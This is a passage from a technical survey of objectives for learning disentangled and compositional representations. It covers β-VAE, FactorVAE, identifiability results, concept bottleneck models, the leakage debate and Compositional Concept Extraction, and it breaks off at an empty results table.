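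Raising β also removes information, and *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that it worsens reconstruction. The model first loses the attribute that matters least for reconstruction. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some models trained with β = 4 ignored a cube's rotation and drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place.

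### FactorVAE and total correlation

Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is the sum of three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

The first term is the mutual information between pictures and embeddings, which measures how much an embedding reveals about its picture. The second is the total correlation. It compares q(z), the distribution of embeddings over the whole dataset, with the product of the coordinates' separate distributions, and it is zero only when the coordinates are independent. The third compares each coordinate's distribution with its prior. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used a decomposition of this kind to argue that the total correlation is the term that matters for disentanglement.

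β-VAE penalises all three parts, including the information that the decoder needs. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) argues that an extra penalty on mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable. Its method, FactorVAE, keeps the VAE loss and adds only

γ · KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)).

Calculating the total correlation exactly would take too much compute, so FactorVAE estimates it. It shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of embeddings, which removes any dependence between the coordinates. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real embeddings from shuffled ones. *Gromov-Wasserstein Autoencoders* (2022) gives the total correlation as the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real embeddings, where D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is real. Chen's β-TCVAE estimates the same quantity without a discriminator.

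Of the four arrangements in the earlier examples, the square has a total correlation of 0 without encoder noise, while the rotated square, the parallelogram and the tetrahedron each have 1 bit. The penalty therefore selects the square, but it doesn't determine which corner belongs to which combination. Swapping the red sphere and the blue sphere leaves the total correlation at 0 but produces the embedding from the earlier discussion of symmetry groups, from which no linear probe can read the colour. *Disentangling by Factorising* warns that low total correlation is not enough for meaningful disentanglement.

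When attributes are correlated, the penalty can be lower for the wrong arrangement. Suppose red cubes and blue spheres each make up 40% of the data, and blue cubes and red spheres 10% each. The square then has a total correlation of 0.28 bits, while the incorrect version with exchanged corners still has 0. Requiring independent coordinates is also too strict when one attribute needs two coordinates, as a circle of hues does. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) reconsiders the penalty for embeddings that are only partly disentangled.

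### Why pictures alone are not enough

Exchanging two corners is a small case of a general problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for two or more independent, continuous attributes, infinitely many transformations mix all the attributes without changing their joint distribution. The construction has four steps:

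1. Replace each attribute's value with its percentile, which makes every attribute uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate these values so that each new one depends on all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables have the same distribution after any rotation.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For example, an object may have independent horizontal and vertical positions, each uniform between 0 and 1. Moving it from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.84) changes the corresponding normal values from (0, 0) to (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back to uniform values gives (0.24, 0.76). The same steps leave the starting point at (0.5, 0.5), so the vertical move changes both transformed coordinates.

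A decoder can undo the mixing before it generates a picture, so it can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as a decoder that works from the original attributes. A method that learns only from pictures gets identical data in both cases, so it can't identify the correct attributes in both. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar result in 1999 for independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures.

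The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of pictures, but not one that relies on further assumptions. In the linear example, β-VAE succeeds because its encoder noise is independent across coordinates and the attributes move the picture in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

Recent theory makes such assumptions explicit. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) defines factors by orthogonality instead of statistical independence, meaning that small changes in different factors must change the picture in perpendicular directions. It argues that such factors can be recovered without labels. Whether real attributes meet this condition depends on the picture. Moving a square to the right brightens its right edge and darkens its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both, so the two changes are perpendicular. Moving a heart upwards and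 enlarging it generally produce changes that aren't perpendicular. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also derives guarantees from how attributes produce the picture, and these cover whole subspaces, so an attribute may have several dimensions.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, by training more than 12,000 models across six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

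Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation didn't reliably identify the good models, which makes this variation matter more. Settings chosen with labels did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score changed too, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

As the penalty grew, the total correlation of embeddings that include the encoder's noise generally fell, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the embedding, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose. Noise can hide dependence between coordinates. For example, if two coordinates both have means of 0.1 for half of the pictures and −0.1 for the rest, their means are perfectly correlated, but adding independent noise of variance 0.99 to each coordinate reduces the correlation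 to 0.01.

### Pairs of pictures

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs of observations that share some factors can be enough to separate the factors, even if nobody records which ones changed. Two frames from a video of a robot arm form such a pair when some joints move between them and others don't.

A vertical move changes one number if horizontal and vertical position have separate coordinates, but it changes both numbers if each coordinate mixes the two positions. The two versions produce the same single pictures, but they produce different pairs if the method assumes that some coordinates stay fixed in each pair.

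The proof requires continuous attributes, a smooth and invertible mapping from attributes to pictures, unlimited data and a known number of changed attributes. For each attribute, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that two randomly chosen pairs both keep fixed. If colour and shape always changed together, the method could not separate them. Under these conditions, the method recovers every attribute, up to the order of the coordinates and a rescaling of each one.

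The practical version estimates what changed by computing, for each coordinate, the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two pictures. It treats a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, and replaces that coordinate's two distributions with an average. The decoder must then rebuild both pictures, with the β-VAE loss applied to each. Because a shared coordinate has the same distribution for both pictures, the other coordinates must encode any difference between them.

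Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 trained on single pictures, across five datasets. Training on pairs gave clearly better disentanglement, and the reconstruction loss was enough to select good models without labels. In most cases β = 1 worked best, which suggests that the improvement came from the pairs rather than from a stronger penalty on information. Results were also better when the pictures in a pair differed in fewer ways.

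Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* what is guaranteed when someone knows what a pair shares. They split disentanglement into two requirements. For example, a coordinate is consistent with colour if fixing the coordinate fixes the colour, and restricted to colour if changing the coordinate changes nothing else.

Pairs known to share only their colour guarantee consistency but not restriction. Suppose z₁ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the decoder draws a cube when z₁z₂ = 1 and a sphere when z₁z₂ = −1. Fixing z₁ fixes the colour, so this decoder can reproduce all the pairs, but changing z₁ alone also changes the shape. Adding pairs known to share only their shape rules out this decoder, because fixing z₂ would then have to fix the shape. Pairs in which only the colour changes guarantee restriction but not consistency. Either kind of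 pair guarantees full disentanglement if there are pairs for every attribute. Labels for which of two objects is larger guarantee consistency for size.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models to satisfy either consistency or restriction for one attribute, and found that the two properties were strongly correlated across the models. The training pairs didn't guarantee this correlation, so it must come from the networks themselves. Wrong information about pairs can make disentanglement worse, as it did when Locatello's group told a method that only one attribute had changed although others had changed too.

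### Held-out combinations

The usual argument for disentanglement was that a model with separate coordinates for shape and position could handle a shape in a new position. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this on dSprites and 3DShapes in *The role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. 3DShapes images show one object in a room and vary its shape, size and orientation, and the colours of the object, wall and floor. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs with β of 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with γ of 20, 50 and 100, then had each model reconstruct images absent from training.

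The amount they held out varied. In the easiest dSprites test, they divided each of the five attributes into three bins and held out one of the 243 resulting cells, smallish ellipses in one corner at certain angles. A harder test held out every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of all combinations, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. An extrapolation test held out every shape on the right.

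All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, whatever their disentanglement score. In place of the missing squares, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right position, and more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. A decoder trained directly on the true attribute values, which are perfectly disentangled by construction, had lower error but still failed to draw the missing squares.

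The researchers also had the model redraw one picture with a single attribute copied from another, because rebuilding a picture doesn't require a model to recombine anything.

| Removed from training | Disentanglement score | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small cell of combinations | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| All combinations of some concepts | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of one attribute's range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

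(The errors are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.)

The networks were small, and the main results came from three seeds per setting. But poor disentanglement can't easily explain why the decoder failed with perfect inputs. Training determines the decoder's output only for the combinations it includes, so a flexible network can produce almost anything for an unseen combination such as "square" plus "right".

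The encoder also fails on combinations held out from training. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained models that typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95 and checked where they embedded these combinations. The embeddings were shifted towards those of combinations from training. Encoders trained with labels to output the true attribute values showed the same shift. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues doesn't rule out this failure, because it takes the embeddings of all combinations as given.

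The same models succeeded when the held-out concepts affected different parts of the picture, such as floor colour and wall colour. An encoder can then learn each colour from its own pixels. But shape and position together determine the same pixels, so the encoder has to learn how they interact. Montero and colleagues concluded that disentanglement on the training data doesn't show that a model has learned how attributes combine.

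This seems to conflict with a result from the work on pairs. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise, for example, shape from red objects only, then tested them on other colours. More disentangled embeddings gave higher accuracy. But the encoder had trained on all the combinations, and only the classifier's training left some out. The correlation between additivity and accuracy in pretrained vision models comes from a similar set-up. Disentanglement may therefore help a classifier use a good encoder without helping the encoder handle new combinations.

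The benefit is uncertain even with a fixed encoder. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on held-out pairs of shape and size. Accuracy was at chance on dSprites and MPI3D. On 3DShapes, some models got nearly 30% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. One explanation is that a classifier trained without yellow circles can learn that yellow things aren't circles, even if colour has its own coordinate. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 of the dSprites models from the large comparison of unsupervised methods. All had some additive structure but deviated substantially from it, and they mostly did poorly on tasks with new combinations.

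Later work has largely confirmed the negative result and helped explain it. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that networks given fully disentangled inputs usually mixed the attributes again in later layers, and that they handled new combinations by superposing memorised training examples. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that some pairs of attributes, such as size and height in MPI3D, were much harder than others across many models, and suggested interaction between the attributes as a possible cause.

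Architecture may help more than a penalty on the embedding. Object-centric models, which give each object in a scene its own embedding, had already done well with new combinations of objects. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that they also do well with new combinations of a single object's properties, though an important limitation remains. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described interacting attributes as the hard case for existing approaches.

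## Objectives that use concept labels

Concept labels remove the guesswork about which attributes an embedding should separate, because the loss can refer to each concept directly. The simplest design that uses them is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. An encoder g turns a picture into one number per concept, and a second network f, often a single linear layer, predicts the task label from these numbers alone. For a photograph of a bird, the numbers might stand for "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the task is to name the species. The loss is

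L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + α · L_concept(g(x), c),

where y is the task label, c is the list of concept labels and α sets the weight of the concept loss, which is usually a cross-entropy for each concept.

This version trains both networks jointly. In independent training, g learns only from the concept labels and f learns only from the true concepts, so f doesn't receive g's outputs until after training. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs.

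The design also allows interventions. If the model misses the black wings, an expert can overwrite the number for that concept, and f recomputes the species. This works as intended only if the number represents black wings and nothing else.

### Correct predictions with extra information

The concept loss doesn't prevent a concept's representation from encoding other concepts too. Suppose a model represents colour with one number and predicts red when that number is positive. Let the red cube have 12, the red sphere 10, the blue cube −10 and the blue sphere −12. All four predictions are correct, and no object adds more than 0.00005 to the cross-entropy, so training on this loss would barely move 12 and 10 closer together. But the number also identifies the shape. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in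 the worst case a concept's representation could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the concept loss.

This extra information can reduce the task loss. If the species depends on a feature that nobody labelled, joint training favours encoding that feature in the concept numbers, because the picture affects the prediction only through them. An intervention then does damage, because overwriting the colour with a standard value for "red" erases the difference between 12 and 10, along with any information f was getting from it.

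Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself, and it has two forms. Write C_i for the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i for its representation and I for mutual information. There is inter-concept leakage if

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

for some other concept j, and task leakage if

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

In the example, when all combinations are equally common, the true colour provides no information about shape, but the colour number provides one bit. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of task leakage with news articles. Early in training, the model's score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but its distribution also differed clearly between food, music and technology articles, although athletics has little to do with any of them.

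### Impurity scores

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, and the disentanglement scores from the previous decade are poorly suited to these models. Those scores assume one number per concept and usually treat any correlation between concepts as a fault, but many of the true concepts in CUB, the standard bird dataset, are strongly correlated. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares representations with the labels themselves.

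Their oracle impurity score starts from a k × k purity matrix for k concepts. For entry (i, j), one trains a small nonlinear network to predict concept j from the representation of concept i and records the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A second matrix contains the same values with the true label of concept i as the input. The score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(Ĉ, C) − π(C, C)‖_F,

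where π is the purity matrix and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another way to write this is twice the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of AUCs, so it ranges from 0 to 1. (This purity differs from the purity of a subspace in Naowarat and colleagues' framework, which is an error rate.)

If the colour number also reveals the shape but the shape number doesn't reveal the colour, one of the four entries is off by 0.5 and the score is 0.5. With 112 concepts, as in the usual version of CUB, a single leak of the same severity contributes only 0.009. A low score is therefore better evidence against widespread leakage than against a few severe leaks.

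The oracle score tests concepts one at a time and can miss information spread across several representations. To detect this information, the niche impurity score excludes, for each concept j, all representations whose absolute correlation with the true label exceeds a threshold β, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. The score is the AUC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean no impurity.

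But the score can exceed 0.5 without any leakage. Suppose a representation ranks its own concept perfectly but has a correlation of ρ with the label, and no other representation carries any information about the concept. For thresholds below ρ, the concept's own representation is set aside, so the AUC is 0.5. For thresholds above ρ, the classifier can use that representation, so the AUC is 1. The average is 1 − ρ/2, which is 0.55 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.7 for ρ = 0.6. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the niche score appeared to fall as leakage rose in the models it compared.

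Both impurity scores also fail to detect when a model predicts concepts from the wrong part of an image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested this using scenes with two objects. Neither score distinguished models that did this a lot from models that did it little, because both compare representations only with labels. Detecting the fault required altering parts of the image and checking which concept predictions changed.

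Almudévar and colleagues offer some support for the oracle score. They withheld some attributes from the concept labels and directly measured how much information the embeddings contained about them. On each of five datasets, this measurement's rank correlation with the oracle score across models was between 0.66 and 0.90. The correlation matters in practice because attributes without labels can't be measured directly.

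### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) changes the geometry of an ordinary layer instead of adding a bottleneck. Its module first whitens the layer's outputs, which makes the axes uncorrelated. Whitened data stay white after any rotation, so the module can then rotate them to align each concept's examples with an axis. The task loss trains the rest of the network as usual.

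On the parallelogram, whitening removes the slant, and the rotation then puts colour on one axis and shape on the other.

When the concepts themselves are correlated, this constraint forces the axes to either include something besides the concept or miss part of it. If two labels have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated axes can have an average correlation with their own labels of at most (√1.8 + √0.2)/2, or 0.89. Values of the same attribute are always correlated, because a red object is never blue. With three equally common colours, the labels have correlations of −0.5 with one another, and the limit for three uncorrelated axes is 0.82.

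The remaining axes can contain any information, and later layers can use all of them. The paper introducing concept embedding models left whitening out of its comparison because whitening has no clear mechanism for interventions.

### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept may be too little when the labels don't cover everything the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept two vectors, v_i⁺ for when it is present and v_i⁻ for when it is absent. Small layers compute both from the picture. A scoring function shared by all concepts then uses the pair to estimate the probability p_i that the concept is present, and the model mixes the vectors accordingly:

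v_i = p_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) v_i⁻.

A linear task predictor takes the concatenated mixtures for all k concepts as input. The loss is again a task loss plus α times the concept cross-entropy. If the model estimates p_i = 0.1 and an expert knows the concept is present, the expert sets p_i to 1, which replaces a mixture that is 90% "absent" with the pure "present" vector.

A model trained only on its own mixtures may handle such replacements poorly, so a procedure called RandInt also makes them at random during training. For each concept, with some probability (0.25 in later experiments), it replaces p_i with the true label. The gradient from the task loss then reaches only the vector that matches that label.

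The concept loss constrains the two vectors only through the probability p_i. Since the layers compute v_i⁺ afresh for each picture, two red objects can have quite different vectors for "red", and the differences can carry any information that helps with the task. This freedom is deliberate, but its effects appear in measurements of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to predict object shape on MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of an object on a robot arm, without concept labels for shape or arm position. Concept embedding models removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, beyond what the labels revealed, compared with 28.1% for ordinary bottleneck models and 35.0% for networks without any concept training. On Shapes3D, a synthetic dataset, concept embeddings leaked slightly less than ordinary bottlenecks about the attributes relevant to the task, but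 about twice as much about an irrelevant one, orientation (40.9% against 20.6%).

### Penalties on information

Almudévar and colleagues propose to penalise the extra information directly. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds, for each concept j, the quantity I(Z_j; X | C_j), which is what the representation Z_j still reveals about the picture X once the concept is known. They bound it with

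KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)),

where p is the encoder's distribution for this picture and q is a distribution that depends only on the concept's value. Both are normal distributions with variance 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between their means. The researchers fix the means of q in advance: 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. An attribute with several values has one coordinate per value, with 3 for the right one and 0 elsewhere.

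In the earlier example, the red cube at 12 and the red sphere at 10 would now add 40.5 and 24.5 to the loss, and only moving both to 3 would remove the penalty. Interventions also become well defined, because the expert can enter 3. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score, so in practice people use the 95th percentile of the scores.

The table gives the share of uncertainty about unlabelled, task-relevant attributes that the embeddings removed, together with task accuracy, all in percent.

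| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, CUB | Accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept training | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

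The penalty reduces leakage, but on MPI3D it also greatly reduces accuracy, because the labelled concepts contain little information about the shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, since it depended on information that the explanation left out. That is a fair point about whether the explanation is faithful, but few people would deploy such an inaccurate model. On CUB, the bird dataset, the weak and medium penalties caused no measurable loss of task accuracy, but the differences in leakage are also within the reported error. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% with the strongest penalty.

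Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty also improved the most from interventions that corrected their concepts, whereas correcting several concepts sometimes raised the error of ordinary bottleneck models. The methods barely differed on a set of animal photographs, where every model leaked little.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise a larger quantity. Their objective is to maximise

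I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where Z is an earlier layer and C now stands for the concept layer. The last term includes everything the concept layer reveals about the picture, even the concepts themselves. It is the sum of the information about the true concepts and the surplus, and only the surplus is leakage. β-VAE has the same drawback of penalising useful information.

They derive two losses. One estimates I(X; C) and adds it to the usual task and concept losses. The other replaces mutual information with a bound whose concept part is

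(1 − β) · [H(p) − H(p, q)],

where p is the true distribution of the concepts given Z, q is the predicted one, H(p) is an entropy and H(p, q) a cross-entropy. The bracket equals −KL(p ‖ q), so in this formula β merely gives less weight to predicting the concepts correctly. In practice the researchers estimate the entropy separately and stop its gradient from reaching the encoder, because it made training unstable.

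Both losses lowered the impurity scores in every type of bottleneck model tested on CUB. For a jointly trained model, the oracle score fell from 0.047 to 0.020, so the typical error in an AUC fell from about 0.023 to 0.010, and species accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. An improved concept embedding model leaked the most without the penalty (0.087) and still scored 0.061 with it. For an independently trained model, the improvement was smaller than the reported error.

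It is less clear why the penalty works. The two losses gave nearly identical scores, although only one explicitly estimates I(X; C). When Galliamov and colleagues tracked information during training, ordinary bottleneck models sometimes compressed the picture more than the penalised ones. They attribute this to ordinary models discarding useful information along with the noise. That may be right, but then keeping less information about the picture can't alone explain the lower leakage.

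### An explicit leakage loss

Moreau and colleagues turn a measure of task leakage into a loss. Their models read news articles or descriptions of birds along with pictures, using CLIP's two encoders. For each concept,

L_leak = [(Î(ĉ_i; y) − Î(c_i; y)) / H(y)]²,

where ĉ_i is the predicted concept, c_i the labelled one and H(y) the entropy of the task label. The hats on I mark estimates from smoothed distributions, which gradient descent can work with. Squaring penalises representations that know too little about the task as well as those that know too much. The weight of this term rises from zero over the course of training, so that it doesn't disturb the early learning of concepts.

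The loss compares two amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. If a concept's representation omits some legitimate information about the task and gains the same amount from elsewhere, the loss is zero. The loss is also computed for one concept at a time, so it doesn't penalize two representations that reveal the answer only in combination.

The other change is a new task predictor, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which replaces each concept's fixed weight with a learned curve and adds up the results. The idea is that a linear predictor is too rigid, so the encoder distorts the concepts to compensate. The often-cited drops in concept error (from 0.220 to 0.107) and task leakage (from 0.208 to 0.145) come from replacing the linear predictor with the KAN. They are easy to misattribute to the leakage loss, which has its own comparison.

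| Change | Concept error | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|
| From linear predictor to KAN | 0.220 → 0.107 | 0.208 → 0.145 |
| From no leakage loss to leakage loss | 0.170 → 0.158 | 0.279 → 0.075 |

Each row seems to average over both settings of the other change, since the two rows have the same overall mean (about 0.164 for concept error and 0.177 for leakage). If the complete model here is the one in the paper's main results, which has a leakage of 0.005, then leakage would be about 0.27 with neither change, 0.29 with the KAN alone and 0.15 with the loss alone. On that assumption, the KAN reduces leakage only when combined with the loss.

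The complete model classified news articles with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.5% without a bottleneck. The gap was larger on 15 bird species (79.3% against 91.3%), although independent training reached only 66.2%. With a larger CLIP model, however, independent training leaked less on the birds (0.025 against 0.045).

Interventions are better evidence than the leakage score, because training minimises nearly the same quantity that the score measures. On the news articles, this was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers replaced more predicted concept values with the labelled ones, and one competitor got worse. However, the "true" concept values for the news articles came from other models' similarity scores, so any task information in those scores does not count as leakage.

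### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that efforts to remove leakage have gone too far. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model that uses only the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Real sets of labels are nearly always incomplete in this way, so an accurate model must get some information from outside them. Consistent with this, when Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the oracle score of the jointly trained model rose from 0.047 to 0.163.

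On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The representations must preserve whatever the task needs beyond the labelled concepts, and each concept must keep a part of its own that an intervention can change without disturbing the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed objective adds the task loss after replacing every concept with its true value:

L_int = L_task(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

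Storing information where an intervention would overwrite it no longer helps the model. If interventions leave a residual part R unchanged, the lowest possible value of L_int is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term is fixed, so minimising the loss means storing in R the task information missing from C.

The main experiment used only 22 concepts from CUB. A leaky model with 500 extra, unlabelled activations, trained with L_int, identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model. Their concept predictions were about equally good (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939), and the leaky model also did better under interventions. Without L_int, several leaky models barely responded to corrections on this dataset.

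Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the linear task predictors. For each species, the five largest weights in the leaky model included an average of 4.31 of the five largest in the bottleneck model. Two bottleneck models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. Both models therefore give their largest weights to mostly the same concepts, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the other 500 activations contribute to a prediction. Their small weights may add up to a lot, and the advantage of 26 percentage points suggests that they do.

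The paper acknowledges that leakage can make a model ignore interventions, and that the model's explanations are only partial when some of the evidence has no name (although a leak-free model with the same labels can't fully explain the task either). L_int does not guarantee that each concept keeps its own part. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that this will happen because networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. The paper also accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts and cause failures on unfamiliar data, but sets these concerns aside as general problems of neural networks. On one dataset with about 20 pictures per class, the models needed heavy dropout, which switches off the extra activations at random during training, to discourage memorisation.

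The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an additional variable for the task-relevant information that the concepts miss. This information would still be leakage in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense, but it would be explicit. For concept vectors that are meant to combine, the location of the extra information matters more than the amount, because extra information inside the vector for red makes that vector differ from one object to the next, and putting it in separate coordinates avoids this.

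### Separation and additive composition

Most of these objectives reward some form of separation, and only the minimal bottleneck's penalty directly rewards additive composition.

| Objective | Rewards separation | Rewards additive composition |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Each concept must be readable from its own part | No |
| Concept whitening | Yes, with uncorrelated axes | No |
| Concept embeddings with RandInt | Partly, by making interventions effective | No |
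| Minimal bottleneck | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on I(X; C) | Not directly | No |
| Task leakage loss | Only from the task label | No |
| Task loss after interventions | Indirectly | No |

The tetrahedron is already a perfect solution for concept whitening, since its first two axes match colour and shape exactly and the interaction term on the third axis adds no penalty.

Training concept embeddings can even reward interactions between concepts. One of the test datasets in *Concept Embedding Models* has two yes-or-no concepts, and the task label is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. A linear predictor can't compute this label from additive embeddings, so a concept embedding model that solves the task with such a predictor must have an interaction term in its embeddings. Moreau and colleagues' KAN also wouldn't be able to compute the label from additive embeddings that give each concept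 one number, because it adds up a separate function of each number.

A penalty on the total I(X; C) can't distinguish a clean bottleneck from one in which the concepts leak into each other. If the bottleneck already has a number for shape, also encoding the shape in the colour number adds no information about the picture. Both versions carry two bits in the world of two colours and two shapes.

The minimal bottleneck is different because each of its targets depends on only one concept. When the penalty is zero, the red cube's mean is at (3, 3), the red sphere's at (3, −3), the blue cube's at (−3, 3) and the blue sphere's at (−3, −3). These means form the square again, so the embeddings are additive and the attributes orthogonal. The researchers wanted to remove leakage, and additivity is a side effect of fixing one target per concept.

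Even so, the penalty applies only to combinations in the training set. Penalizing squared distance to a fixed target is little different from ordinary training on attribute values, and encoders that Montero and colleagues trained that way still misplaced held-out combinations.

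## Objectives for concepts extracted from a trained model

The concept losses above require training the model's encoder. Most models that people want to explain have already been trained, and retraining a large language model to give every concept a fixed target is rarely practical. Instead, one can leave the model unchanged and add the structural terms to the loss of a smaller extractor, which learns concept vectors from the model's embeddings. The terms then affect only which of many possible descriptions of those embeddings the extractor learns.

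### Compositional Concept Extraction

Stein and colleagues designed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) to find concepts in embeddings that have no concept labels. Based on their theorem about random embeddings, whatever its weaknesses, they looked for concept vectors that are orthogonal across attributes but not necessarily within one. Principal component analysis makes all its directions orthogonal, even those for two values of the same attribute, such as red and blue, while ordinary clustering imposes no orthogonality. CCE produces the pattern they wanted by searching for one whole attribute at a time.

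The user chooses the number of attributes, the number K of concepts in each and the dimension of each attribute's subspace. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick an initial subspace and project all the embeddings onto it.
2. Sort the projected embeddings into K clusters with spherical k-means, which groups vectors by direction.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace by one gradient step, so that the clusters separate better.
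4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they converge. The K cluster centres are the concepts of one attribute.
5. Subtract from every embedding its projection onto the subspace, and start again for the next attribute.

The gradient step increases

Sil(ZP, L) + Σ_k cos(C_k Pᵀ, Ĉ_k),

where the rows of Z are the embeddings, the orthonormal columns of P span the subspace and L lists the cluster of each embedding. Sil is the silhouette score. For each point it compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b), so tight and well-separated clusters score close to 1. In the second term, C_k is the centre of cluster k within the subspace and Ĉ_k is the mean of the same embeddings in the full space. This term guards against overfitting, because in hundreds of dimensions some projection will separate almost any grouping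 of a few points.

CCE separates colour from shape in the square. Projecting onto the colour axis puts all red objects at 1 and all blue ones at −1, which maximises both terms. Removing that axis then leaves only shape.

The parallelogram is harder because step 5 forces the vectors of different attributes to be orthogonal. The true vectors for red and cube are 37 degrees apart, so at least one of the extracted vectors must be off by at least 26 degrees. Orthogonality among CCE's concepts therefore comes from the algorithm and is not evidence about the model.

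On the tetrahedron, each of the three coordinates splits the objects into two perfect clusters. One of these splits groups the red cube with the blue sphere, and CCE scores it as highly as the splits by colour and shape. The ambiguity is worse with nine equidistant combinations. They can be sorted into three groups of three in 280 ways, all of which can reach the maximum score, but only two of these sort by colour or shape. If CCE finds colour and shape among nine combinations, those groupings must be more clearly separated in the embeddings than the others.

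This happened with CLIP's embeddings of the CLEVR subset. The table compares CCE with other methods that use no labels, and with averages of labelled embeddings, which stand in for the true concepts. Reconstruction is the compositionality score described earlier (lower is better), and cosine is the average similarity to the labelled averages. The last three columns give the mean average precision in predicting combinations from their two concepts.

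| Concept vectors | Reconstruction, CLEVR | Cosine, CLEVR | Prediction, CLEVR | Prediction, CUB | Prediction, Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
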